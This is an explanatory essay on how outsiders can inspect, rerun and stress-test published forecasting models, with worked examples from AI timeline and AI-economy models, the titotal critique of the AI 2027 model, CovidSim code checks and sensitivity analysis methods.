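The five questions don't cover two other inputs that vary across the three scenarios. One is the number of new tasks for people that arise as AI automates existing ones. In the modest scenario, one new task arises for every two automated, compared with one for every four in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme one. The other input is how quickly the rest of the economy advertises new jobs. Korinek and colleagues kept both inputs at the substantial scenario's values for their survey respondents. If the explorer treats visitors'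 answers the same way, someone who enters the extreme scenario's values for all five questions will not get the extreme scenario.

The number of new tasks makes a large difference to labour's share. In the simpler version of the equations, which leaves out unemployment, that share is about 45 percent in the extreme scenario. Creating one new task for every four automated, with all other inputs unchanged, raises it to about 50 percent.

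The model also leaves out much that could matter by 2030. Anthropic lists government policy, business cycles, changes in total demand, financial disruption, catastrophic risks and highly capable robots. Korinek and colleagues add that the model assumes displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in the new one, although earlier studies found that they lose pay. The model doesn't count what AI does for people at home, most of which falls outside GDP.

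Anthropic does not appear to have released the explorer's code. The explorer's page links to the technical report but not to a code repository. A programmer could still build a copy from the report's equations and its steps for solving the model.

### A flowchart that users can redraw

The Map of AI Futures, one person's side project, is a flowchart of questions about how AI might develop, with a slider for the probability of each answer. It does not simulate an economy or a research lab. Every probability is conditional, meaning it applies only if the earlier answers have led to that point. The site multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results to get separate totals for good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes.

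Consider an invented flowchart with three questions. A user gives an 80 percent chance that someone builds AI that outperforms people at most work. If that happens, she gives a 40 percent chance that the AI does what its developers intend. If it does, she gives a 50 percent chance that society uses it well. The probability of reaching the good outcome by this path is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percent.

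If she becomes more optimistic about the second question and moves its slider from 40 to 60 percent, the result rises to 24 percent. Users can also click on a point in the Map's flowchart to assume that the world has reached it. If she returns the slider to 40 percent and assumes that the AI already exists, the chance of the good outcome is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent.

Now suppose she thinks that countries might agree to a pause before anyone builds such an AI, and that a pause would give developers time to make it safer. The flowchart has no question about a pause. She could account for one roughly by raising the second slider a little, but to represent it properly she has to add a question. If the chance of a pause is 30 percent, and the chance that the AI does what its developers intend is 70 percent after a pause and 40 percent without one, the second probability becomes 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 ×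 0.4 = 0.49, and the probability of the good outcome rises to just under 20 percent.

Setting the original slider to 49 percent would have given the same total, but only the new flowchart shows how much a pause improves the chance of the good outcome. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause needs to know this. Once the AI exists, that chance is 35 percent if there was a pause and 20 percent if there was not.

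The Map makes this kind of change unusually easy. Its code is on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and its creator invites people to copy it. The questions and connections are in a single text file, so changing them takes hardly any programming.

### Do sliders make a model the user's own?

One early user of the Map of AI Futures set all its sliders to match his views and got an 8.9 percent chance of extinction, a 1.1 percent chance of a good outcome and a 90 percent chance of an ambiguous one. His own estimates were a 10 percent chance of extinction, an 88 percent chance of utopia and a 2 percent chance of something in between. He suspected that the Map lacked some important paths or framed them differently than he would. His views may also have been inconsistent, in which case the mismatch was useful because it exposed the conflict.

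Sliders let users change a model's inputs but not its equations. The argument for them is that the builders supply the arithmetic and users supply the opinions, so the result belongs to whoever entered the numbers. Anthropic's page encourages this view by introducing a visitor's results with the words "You predicted one possible future for the economy". But the visitor predicted only five inputs, and the result also depends on equations she may never have seen. The predicted future is hers only if she would accept those equations too. The argument for sliders therefore assumes that the important disagreements are about the values of the inputs. If people disagree mainly about the model's structure, changing the inputs does not address their main disagreement.

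Anthropic asked economists to review a draft of its technical report and published the criticisms it has not yet resolved. The next table shows how far a visitor could address five of them by changing her answers.

| Reviewers' criticism | What a visitor can do with the five questions |
|---|---|
| The modest scenario understates effects already visible in the data | Enter higher values |
| AI could speed up technological progress by more | Enter higher values, after working out the speed-up herself |
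| Occupations exposed to AI might grow | Nothing |
| The model does not follow individual workers | Nothing |
| The model omits the demand created by building data centres | Nothing |

The dispute over exposed occupations shows how a fixed number can determine a model's result regardless of what users enter. When AI makes contract reviews cheaper, clients order more of them. Whether law firms then need more or fewer people depends on how strongly demand responds, which is governed by the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues set this elasticity at 0.5, so the extra orders absorb only half of the labour that AI saves. Users therefore cannot make knowledge work grow with any set of answers in which AI saves time.

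That holds even if AI never replaces anyone. If a user sets autonomy to zero in the substantial scenario, so that AI only helps workers, and changes nothing else, the report's equations imply that firms would still want about 1.5 percent fewer knowledge workers than before AI. If the user also raises the elasticity to 1.5, firms would want about 1.8 percent more. A reviewer who expects knowledge work to grow could express that view by changing this one number, but none of the five questions covers it. The elasticity is technically an input, but for a visitor who sees only the questions, it is effectively part of the model's structure.

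The criticism about technological progress is more fundamental, because research in this model makes workers more productive but does not produce better AI. In the extreme scenario, faster research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, and Korinek and colleagues say that their figures for innovation are probably a lower bound. The AI Futures Model is built around the feedback from research to better AI that the economic model omits. A visitor who believes in that feedback can enter very high capabilities and productivity, but she is then making the forecast herself, and the explorer only calculates the consequences.

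Changing the inputs can still move the results a long way. With his original settings, Davidson's model put AI that can do almost everything people do at around 2040. With newer figures for computing power and software progress, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of its authors, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was new evidence that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

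The best evidence on structural changes is the AI Futures Project's account of how it revised its own model. Between the model published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and the one released that December, the central date for a superhuman coder moved about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. New parameter estimates accounted for about one of those years, and lower forecasts of computing power and staff for another. Users could in principle have made both of those changes with sliders. The other three years came mostly from changes to the model's structure. Two came from a new treatment of how much AI speeds up research before the milestone, which allowed for diminishing returns and removed a bug. One came from recognising that experiments need computing power, an input missing from the old model that users could not have discovered by moving its sliders.

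The authors themselves can't express all their views through the sliders. Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Halstead thought the August 2026 version omitted automated research on computer hardware, which could shorten the period between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. For each simulation, he therefore randomly limited that period to two, five or ten years, or left it unlimited. He also set a six-month minimum for the period in a quarter of the simulations, because real research might contain delays that the model leaves out. Other users can make such corrections only if they know what the model lacks.

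### Switches, copies and rivals

Builders can answer an objection to a model's structure by adding a setting that lets users choose an alternative. In the AI Futures Model, a user who distrusts time horizons can use a dropdown menu to rely on revenue or coding uplift instead. Users can also decide whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster, a choice that moved Kokotajlo's original date for the Automated Coder by five years. Such settings turn a dispute about structure into one about inputs, which anyone can explore. But the builders have to know about the dispute and consider the alternative worth programming.

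The three methods in the menu gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. Agreement between three separate models would be more encouraging, because these methods share the rest of the model and the same people guessed the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit they may have favoured their existing views without realising it.

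A switch may not satisfy a critic who doubts the evidence behind the model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons measured on tidy test tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on those time horizons implied. A user persuaded by Naam could switch the model to coding uplift, but that relies on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, which also have problems.

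Outsiders have more freedom when they can copy a model, as they can with the Map of AI Futures and Epoch AI's playground. They can also apply an existing model to a new question. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to assess a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI in their own research. In the model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on the model's account of how research proceeds, so readers who doubt that account have reason to doubt the estimates too.

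Readers can sometimes use a model's published equations to test an objection without any code, and the calculation about knowledge workers above needs only a calculator. But following individual workers through the economy, as Anthropic's reviewers wanted, would require a different model, and few visitors to a web page have the time or training to build one.

Specialists can build a rival model instead of editing an existing one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only a few parameters to estimate when AI will take over its own research and development. One of them sets how much the software must improve for the automated share of research tasks to rise from 50 to 73 percent. METR's range for this parameter implies an improvement of between 4.5 and 67 times. At the fivefold yearly improvement that METR assumes for January 2026, the rise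 would take between 11 and 31 months. With so few parameters, a reader can quickly see where the uncertainty comes from, which is much harder in a model with dozens of interacting parts.

Comparing METR's date with those of the AI Futures Model tests more than adjusting any slider can, because the two models have different structures. But they are not fully independent. METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses based on other AI timeline models and on asking around. If the forecasters in this small field share a mistaken belief about how fast software improves, their models could agree and all be wrong.

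## Whether openness lets outsiders reproduce results and find errors

To check the school fair model, a parent could open the committee's spreadsheet, run it and confirm that it gives $1,000 for a wet day. She could also build her own spreadsheet from the committee's notice. If hers gives $1,000 too, the notice probably describes the whole calculation and the committee's spreadsheet follows it. But both totals depend on the judgment that half the visitors stay at home when it rains, which she can check only by counting visitors at a wet fair.

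Openness helps people rerun and rebuild a model, but showing that the model is right about the world takes evidence from outside it. Many advocates of openness still hope that publishing a model will make it more accurate over time, as Homer-Dixon does when he calls the Polycrisis Core Model "corrigible". For publication to have this effect, the authors must release everything the calculation needs, someone competent must examine it and find the errors that matter, and the authors must correct them.

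These premises can be tested against two unusually famous models. One is the timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027*, which a physicist writing as titotal criticized in detail in June 2025. The other is CovidSim, the Imperial College London epidemic model that influenced Britain's first lockdown.

### Missing pieces

The Imperial team published its best-known results on 16 March 2020 in a paper called Report 9. The results suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if nobody took measures to slow the virus. The team did not release its code at once, according to the University of Cambridge, whose researcher Stephen Eglen later reran the model. The code was public by 6 May, when Jones (2020) linked to it in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, and asked readers to find reviewers.

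A team from GitHub worked on the code before its public release, according to John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had helped a little, so the public did not get it exactly as it stood in March. boomzilla's forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model* preserves his posts. The script for reproducing Report 9 came later. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* announced it together with the outcome of Eglen's check, and CODECHECK (2020), the project that certified the rerun, dated its certificate 29 May. Outsiders therefore spent more than ten weeks without the files needed to repeat a calculation that had already influenced national policy.

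The AI Futures Project did better on timing, publishing its code, a program of about 300 lines, with the forecast in April 2025. But the write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal had to work them out from verbal descriptions and the code. The repository also had no code for a chart on the *AI 2027* website that the authors shared on social media. The Polycrisis Core Model is still not fully open, since the Cascade Institute has not released its reasons or its full succession rule.

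### Who looks

At first, titotal was content to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to examine the code because the scenario had become so popular, with almost a million people visiting the website within a few weeks. The critique, which titotal wrote in spare time and without claiming expertise in AI, was almost as long as the write-up it examined. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised titotal for sharing the code behind the critique's graphs and for giving the model's authors a chance to criticise it in turn.

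Other models attract fewer readers. Jones wrote in his message that he had "not had much luck in drumming up reviewers" for earlier epidemic models, when governments were basing decisions on such models. Sarma and colleagues report that two influential models of when AI will match human abilities have never had a systematic independent replication. One of them is Davidson's, although anyone has been able to run it on a web page since 2023. People can check a published model, but they also need a reason to do so. The AI Futures Project gave them one by offering to pay for useful criticism, and it paid titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

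### What titotal found in the equations

The model forecast when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon for an 80 percent success rate and extends it until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that length at ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

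The horizon started at 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that growth would then accelerate, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. titotal turned this description into an equation. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, the time needed for n doublings is

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

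With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the doublings can never take more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, however many there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, 45 months after April 2025. That date does not depend on the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

A Reddit user tested this by starting the model from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each. Under accelerating growth, they delay Lifland's ten-year threshold for a superhuman coder by only about eight months, from month 37 to month 45 (counting 2,000 working hours to a year), even though the AI starts out barely able to do anything.

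AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) defends the curve. It argues that the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that logic, a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would go with a first doubling of about 16 years. This is a reasonable defence of the equation, but the program did not make the adjustment, so a user who changed only the starting horizon got a result that AI Futures Project would reject.

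Another fault concerned the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. Lifland's median estimates were that research already went 1.1 times as fast because of AI and would go 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. The program had to fill in the values between. If p is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the published code calculated

speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ᵖ,

which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. titotal ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past, and found a speed-up of about 0.6 in 2022. That would mean AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. It also contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had sped up one part of the research by 3 to 30 percent.

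titotal concluded that the equation was a bad choice. Lifland said it was a bug, because he had meant to apply the same method only to the part of the speed-up above 1:

speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ᵖ.

This gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1, however far back the model runs. The correction alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

Outsiders did not find every error. titotal noticed that the doublings on the website's chart sped up by much more than the 15 percent in its caption, but could not tell why without the chart's code. Months later the authors found that they had applied the 15 percent to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon. Johnson, however, had already pointed out one of the omissions that the AI Futures Model later corrected. Readers of the code could see that it did not account for the computing power that experiments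 need.

### What the authors accepted

The table sets some of titotal's main criticisms beside the authors' answers.

| Criticism | Authors' answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up formula gives impossible values for the past | Accepted as a bug | Median date moved nine months later |
| The website's chart did not come from the model | Accepted, but they thought it mattered less than titotal did | New chart with real model runs, and a note explaining the difference |
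| One argument for accelerating growth pointed the other way | Accepted | Lifland agreed to delete the argument |
| A 45 percent chance of accelerating growth is too high | Rejected | They now think it should have been higher |
| The starting horizon hardly affects the date | Rejected, because users should change the doubling time too | Same type of curve kept in the next model |
| A curve fitted to benchmark scores never entered the simulation | Partly accepted: the write-up was unclear | Write-up clarified, and benchmark dropped from the next model |
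| The model has too many parts for so little data | Mostly rejected, because leaving parts out would mean adjusting for them by intuition | More parts added in the next model |

The authors also corrected titotal, who had said the write-up left out the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would master the benchmark. The estimates were in a table, and titotal withdrew the criticism.

The corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, along with a few smaller ones the authors made on their own, moved the median date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The original forecast had already reached a wide audience, and people who read the scenario in April 2025 may not have heard about this large change. The AI Futures Project calls such revisions normal in a young field and argues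 that publishing a flawed model is better than relying on unstated intuition.

This case therefore supports the premise that authors respond to criticism. The authors paid their critics, corrected the code and added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". But they mostly fixed mistakes, such as a formula that did something they never intended. When titotal objected to a judgment, they usually kept it, and rerunning the model could not have settled the disagreement. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the past almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other predicted a time horizon of a few months. The authors said they agreed with that part of the critique and would have been happy to publish it on their own blog.

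### What the CovidSim rerun showed

The release of CovidSim's code set off a public argument about its quality. *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020), a news story in *Nature*, quotes one critic who said the code looked "horrible", but that this was to be expected from scientists who are not software specialists. A harsher online review, which a forum user called (=_=) (2020) quoted, ended by suggesting that "all academic epidemiology be defunded" and its work left to insurers.

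Eglen instead ran the code and compared the output with the files of Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team. After he processed the runs with Ferguson's scripts, the two sets of summary files were identical. The numbers in Report 9 differed slightly from the rerun, mostly by less than 5 percent, but the trends and main findings were the same. Differences of this size, at most 25,000 in a projection of 500,000 deaths, could hardly have changed the policy argument.

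The rerun countered the accusation that nobody could get the published results out of the code. It did not show that the results were right, and Eglen did not review the epidemiology. It also could not rule out bugs, because a bug gives the same wrong answer every time the code is run. A similar check of the *AI 2027* code would have reproduced the forecast of August 2027 even though the code contained a faulty formula.

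Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models*, used the public files to compare CovidSim with the standards that engineers apply to software for cars and aircraft, where a failure can kill people. They found that it fell short. Like Eglen, they did not assess the epidemiology. Their finding is compatible with his, since badly organised code can still calculate correctly, but it means that errors would be harder to spot and easier to introduce when somebody changes the program.

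A team in Edinburgh used the released code for its own calculations and concluded that CovidSim had produced good forecasts, according to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. This was a more demanding test than a rerun and came closer to checking the model against real events. But, as with many scenario models, it could not check every projection. The figure of half a million deaths assumed that the country took no measures, and Britain locked down, so nobody could observe whether that figure was right.

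### Four successful reruns

It would be useful to know how often a published model with shared code runs successfully in someone else's hands. The checks of epidemic models in 2020 give a few examples, but not a rate. Besides Report 9, Eglen certified at least three other models that researchers used to study the pandemic:

- Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008*, found a model of infections and hospital demand in the UK mostly straightforward to rerun, though the analysis took several days.
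- Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, needed several hours of computing for another Imperial model, which estimated the effects of interventions in Europe. The authors had supplied all the code and a file that recreated the software it needed.
- Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, obtained results "qualitatively similar" to those of an Imperial report on American states, though the absolute values differed.

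All four reruns succeeded, though by slightly different standards. But the models were not a random sample. Researchers supply their own code and data to Codecheck, so those with missing files or broken programs have good reason not to take part. The sample is also small. Even if only half of all models could be rerun, four chosen at random would all succeed about one time in 16.

To calculate a meaningful success rate, someone would have to list the published models in a field that share their code, try to rerun every one and report the failures. They would also have to separate models that ran as delivered from those that ran only with the authors' help. For editable scenario models, they would need to record whether the dated reference version is still available, because a web page may keep working while the authors change its defaults.

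### Why a judgment needs a recorded reason

Outsiders need only the input values to rerun a model, but to decide whether a value is a mistake, they also need to know why it was chosen. If the school fair committee writes only "half stay home", a parent can replace the number but can't dispute it. If the committee writes "half, because 200 people came when it rained in 2014", she can check that against the 2014 receipts.

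One of titotal's successful criticisms concerned a reason of this kind. The write-up argued that growth in time horizons was more likely to be accelerating because companies had begun to release their AIs sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this change has the opposite effect. If companies took longer to release older AIs, those AIs reached their abilities earlier than their release dates suggest, so the same progress took more time and the real growth is slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. If he had published only the 45 percent figure, nobody could have discovered that one of the reasons for it pointed in the wrong direction.

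The AI Futures Project admits that its write-ups were not precise enough to show which speed-up formula Lifland had intended. The best evidence came indirectly from the code, which stored each speed-up with 1 already subtracted, an odd choice if he had wanted the published version. Without a written formula, titotal could see that the results were implausible but could not tell whether the formula was a mistake or a deliberate choice.

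Anyone rebuilding the model from the write-up would have faced the same gap and had to choose a formula. A different choice would have given a different date. That mismatch would have been useful because it would have led to the unexplained step, which a rerun would not have revealed. *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models*, a 2021 case study of a COVID-19 simulation, likewise treats rebuilding a model as worthwhile whether or not the new version produces the same policy prescriptions.

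Written-out calculations also let readers find errors in the defence of a model. In a footnote to their response, the forecasters calculate how fast time horizons had grown since they published the forecast. The horizon rose from 15 to 26 minutes between 1 April and 7 August 2025. They count this interval as 3.2 months and get a doubling time of about four months, but it is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months. They took their four-month figure to match the faster recent trend, but 5.3 months is about midway between that trend and the older seven-month one. The error has little effect on their overall case, and readers can find it only because the forecasters showed the calculation.

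### Cost, scarce reviewers and hostile critics

Checking takes work that somebody has to pay for or do for free. Cambridge's mathematics department, DAMTP, used its faculty's high-performance computer to rerun all the CovidSim simulations, and a second researcher helped Eglen. Authors also have to tidy their code, write documentation and answer critics. The AI Futures Project took about six months to publish its full response to titotal, partly because it was building a new model.

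Much of this effort, however, is needed only once per model, and good preparation reduces it. Eglen found the European model straightforward because it came with everything needed to run it. The Imperial team later deposited Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon's *CovidSim Report 9*, a set of files for reproducing the results tables, so the next person does not have to start from scratch. For a small scenario model, such as the Polycrisis Core Model or Anthropic's economic model, an ordinary computer should be enough, and the main requirement is the attention of someone who understands the subject.

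Such people are scarce, and those who volunteer tend to choose famous models. A bounty helps, though $500 is little for a critique as long as titotal's. Sarma and colleagues propose permanent groups at universities, in government and elsewhere that would challenge the main assumptions of influential AI forecasts and compare predictions with outcomes. The groups would be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Horner and Symons want funders to require high software standards for epidemic models that directly affect public policy. Both proposals would direct scrutiny towards models that affect decisions, whether or not those models are famous.

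The objection that hostile critics will exploit published code is harder to answer. Publishing code gives opponents faults to cite, and most readers can't tell a serious fault from a badly named variable. In the CovidSim thread, one reader complained that an article attacking the model had quoted Carmack very selectively. Carmack's full posts welcomed the release and supported public code for any model that might influence policy. A team that expects such treatment may reasonably prefer to keep its code private.

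Keeping the code private did not protect the Imperial team, though. Its model's influence attracted intense scrutiny anyway, and the delay in releasing the code gave critics a legitimate complaint alongside their weaker ones. The release also made Eglen's rebuttal possible. When code is public, anyone who alleges a fault can correct it, rerun the model and report how much the result changes. In the *AI 2027* model, correcting one short formula moved the median by nine months. Critics who call CovidSim's code horrible can likewise be asked to show how much its faults change the results.

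## What a sensitivity test shows

A disputed input matters only if the result depends on it. A sensitivity test checks this by changing inputs and recording how far the result moves. Anyone who drags a slider back and forth to see its effect is doing a simple one. *Addressing Uncertainty in MultiSector Dynamics Research*, an online textbook by Reed, Hadjimichael and colleagues for people who model energy, water and land together, describes more systematic versions. Modellers use them to decide which inputs to research further and which to hold fixed, or to find the conditions that lead to a particular outcome.

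### Four tests of the school fair

The committee's wet-day total of $1,000 depends on three inputs. Suppose the committee thinks the number of dry-day visitors (400) could be from 300 to 500, the share who stay home (50 percent) from 25 to 75 percent, and spending per visitor ($5) from $4 to $6.

A one-at-a-time test changes one input and leaves the others at their defaults. When the share who stay home changes, the takings range from $500 to $1,500. They range from $750 to $1,250 when the number of visitors changes, and from $800 to $1,200 when spending changes. The judgment about how many people stay home in the rain therefore affects the takings most.

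A two-way test changes two inputs together. If 75 percent stay home and the rest spend only $4, the fair takes in $400, less than it would with either change alone.

In a threshold test, the tester picks a result that would change a decision and works backwards to the inputs that would produce it. If hiring a tent costs $800, the fair covers the cost as long as no more than 60 percent stay home. If visitors spend only $4 each, the limit falls to 50 percent, which is the committee's default.

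A global test varies all the inputs at once across their full ranges. Here the takings range from $300 to $2,250. With three inputs, the committee could try four values of each in 4³ = 64 runs. Four values of each of 33 inputs would take more than 70 billion billion runs, so testers of large models sample the combinations. One-at-a-time tests remain popular because they need few runs. A basic one takes one run per input plus one at the defaults, but it explores very little of what the model can do.

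### How much each input explains

Global tests often report how much of the variance in the result each input explains. Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the result. To calculate it, hold Xᵢ at one value and average the result over all values of the other inputs. Repeat this for every value of Xᵢ, take the variance of those averages, and divide it by the total variance of the result.

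If every value in the committee's ranges is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the share who stay home explains 69 percent of the variance in the wet-day takings. The number of visitors explains 17 percent and spending 11 percent. The remaining 3 percent comes from interactions, since an extra dollar per visitor brings in more when more people come.

Interactions can also account for everything. Let Y = X₁ × X₂, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of each other. Whatever the value of X₁, the average of Y is X₁ times the average of X₂, which is zero. The averages never vary, so

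S₁ = Var(0) / Var(Y) = 0,

and S₂ is zero for the same reason. Yet Y does vary. Its variance is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, and anyone who knows both inputs knows Y exactly. Each input alone explains none of the variance and the two together explain all of it. A modeller who kept only the inputs with high first-order indices would discard both.

The total index avoids this mistake because it includes all of an input's interactions. Here it equals 1 for both inputs. Reed and colleagues advise modellers to consider interactions before treating an input as unimportant.

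The result of a one-at-a-time test of the same product depends on the defaults. Moving X₁ has no effect on Y if X₂ starts at 0, but the same movement takes Y from −1 to 1 if X₂ starts at 1. On a web page, a slider that appears to do nothing may therefore have a large effect once the user has moved another one.

### Editing one judgment in a small matrix

In the school fair model, a small change to an input changes the takings slightly. CIB results can stay the same through several edits and then change abruptly, because a scenario is either consistent or not. The invented three-descriptor matrix in Homer-Dixon's April 2026 slides is small enough to show this. It has two consistent scenarios, (A,A,C) and (B,A,A).

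In that matrix, state A of descriptor 3 gives a score of −3 to state A of descriptor 1 and +3 to state B. A user who thinks this influence is too strong might weaken it one point at a time, keeping the two scores equal and opposite. The table shows the totals that descriptor 1 receives in (B,A,A), and the weights under the local succession rule if tied descriptors keep their current states.

| Strength of the influence | Total for A | Total for B | Is (B,A,A) consistent? | Weight of (A,A,C) | Weight of (B,A,A) |
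|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | −2 | 2 | Yes | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | Yes | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, on a tie | 7 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | No | 12 | None |

The first edit changes neither the consistent scenarios nor their weights. The second keeps both scenarios but swaps their weights, so a user who looked only at the list of consistent scenarios would miss the change. The third removes (B,A,A), and all 12 starting scenarios lead to (A,A,C).

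Other judgments in the matrix matter less. It contains nine groups of scores that are not already zero. Erasing each group on its own leaves the same two consistent scenarios in five cases. In two cases (B,A,A) disappears, in one (A,A,C) disappears, and in one a third scenario, (B,B,A), becomes consistent on a tie. A user who tried the five harmless edits first could easily conclude that the result was robust.

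Two edits that each leave a scenario in place can remove it when combined. State A of descriptor 2 gives descriptor 1 scores of 1 for A and −1 for B. If the user only doubles these scores, (B,A,A) survives by two points. If she only weakens the influence of descriptor 3 to strength 1, it survives on a tie. If she makes both edits, the totals become 1 for A and −1 for B, and the scenario no longer survives.

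A computer could test the 1,832 judgments in the Polycrisis Core Model one at a time, but they form about 1.7 million pairs, so the narrowest leads are a good place to start. In version 2.5, Hope's narrowest lead was two points. Under the zero-sum rule, a point taken from Hope's state has to go to another state. Moving one point to the closest rival would produce a tie, and moving two would make Hope inconsistent.

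### Do scoring errors cancel out?

The Cascade team expects its scoring errors to be unbiased on the whole and to cancel each other out. Unbiased random errors do partly cancel when added together, but how much they cancel depends on which result a user cares about.

The team's comparison with Claude's scores roughly indicates how large the errors are. The two sets differed by one point on 46 percent of the judgments and by at least two on 14 percent. If both scorers were equally error-prone and their errors were independent, a typical error in each set was at least 0.7 points.

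Errors of this size hardly matter for the total impact score, which is the sum of 110 judgments. They would typically shift it by about 0.7 × √110, or 7 points. Hope's total in version 3.0 is 85, so the team's premise works well here.

Consistency is more sensitive to scoring errors. A scenario has to pass a separate test for each of its 11 descriptors, and a wide lead in one cannot make up for a deficit in another. Each test compares the current state's total with a rival's, and each total is the sum of ten scores. The typical error in the difference is about 0.7 × √20, or 3 points, which is larger than Hope's narrowest lead in version 2.5. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, a true lead of two points would be reversed about one time in four. Reversals are somewhat more likely than this because scores must sum to zero, so wrongly adding a point to one state also lowers its rivals' scores.

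Errors that point in the same direction do not cancel. Suppose the team overrated each of the 110 influences that make up Hope's total impact score by one point. The corrected score would be 85 − 110 = −25, which would make Hope inconsistent. In a matrix whose groups sum to zero, the totals for a descriptor's states also sum to zero, so the highest of them cannot be negative. A consistent scenario uses the highest-scoring state of each descriptor, so its total score cannot be negative either. Random one-point errors in the same 110 judgments would typically move the score by only about ten points. Overrating every influence by a full point is an extreme case. A shared error of half a point would leave a score of 30, and Hope might still be consistent.

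One plausible source of shared bias is that people who think well of one condition may expect it to bring about other good ones. In version 3.0, nine of Hope's 11 states have the team's highest wellbeing rating for their descriptor, and seven of the 11 states in the Mad Max scenario have the lowest. This pattern may be accurate, since peace, health and good government do often support one another. But it would also appear if the scorers had exaggerated how much good things go together. A second scorer with the same tendency would reproduce it, so Claude's similar version of Hope doesn't show whether the pattern is accurate.

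A better test would weaken every score by which one highly rated state promotes another, then check whether Hope remains consistent. The comparison with Claude is the closest thing to a robustness test the team has presented, but it changed all the scores at once, so it does not show which judgments each scenario depends on.

Tests that treat the matrix as uncertain seem to be rare. Ross adds one to CIB and notes that existing overviews of the method include no equivalent for pathways over time. His program draws many matrices from a range of possible scores and follows a pathway through each. This can produce futures that seldom or never appear under the central matrix. He keeps these runs separate from those under a different "world", a complete alternative matrix based on another account of how the system works. Random draws suit independent scoring errors, while an alternative matrix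 can represent a shared bias if someone has thought of that bias.

Ross warns against reading the share of runs that end in a given future as its probability. In his illustration, the alternative worlds differ in the size of their shocks as well as in their matrices, so a difference between two worlds cannot be attributed to the matrix alone. He also cites critics in risk assessment who say that consistency rules can leave very few scenarios, or none.

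### One curve that moves the date by decades

The AI Futures Model has numerical outputs, but it can be as sensitive to one judgment as the small matrix is. METR counted 33 parameters in the original version and found that one, which sets whether doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The builders also found, in a basic sensitivity analysis, that a few inputs matter much more than the rest. The five main sliders on the website control the most influential ones.

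With Kokotajlo's inputs, making every doubling equally hard delayed the date by five years, to 2034. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the recent pace, which moved the date earlier, to 2030. One reader who made only the first change on the website got 2042, presumably because the page opened with Eli Lifland's inputs at the time. So the same edit can delay the date by five years or considerably more, depending on the other settings.

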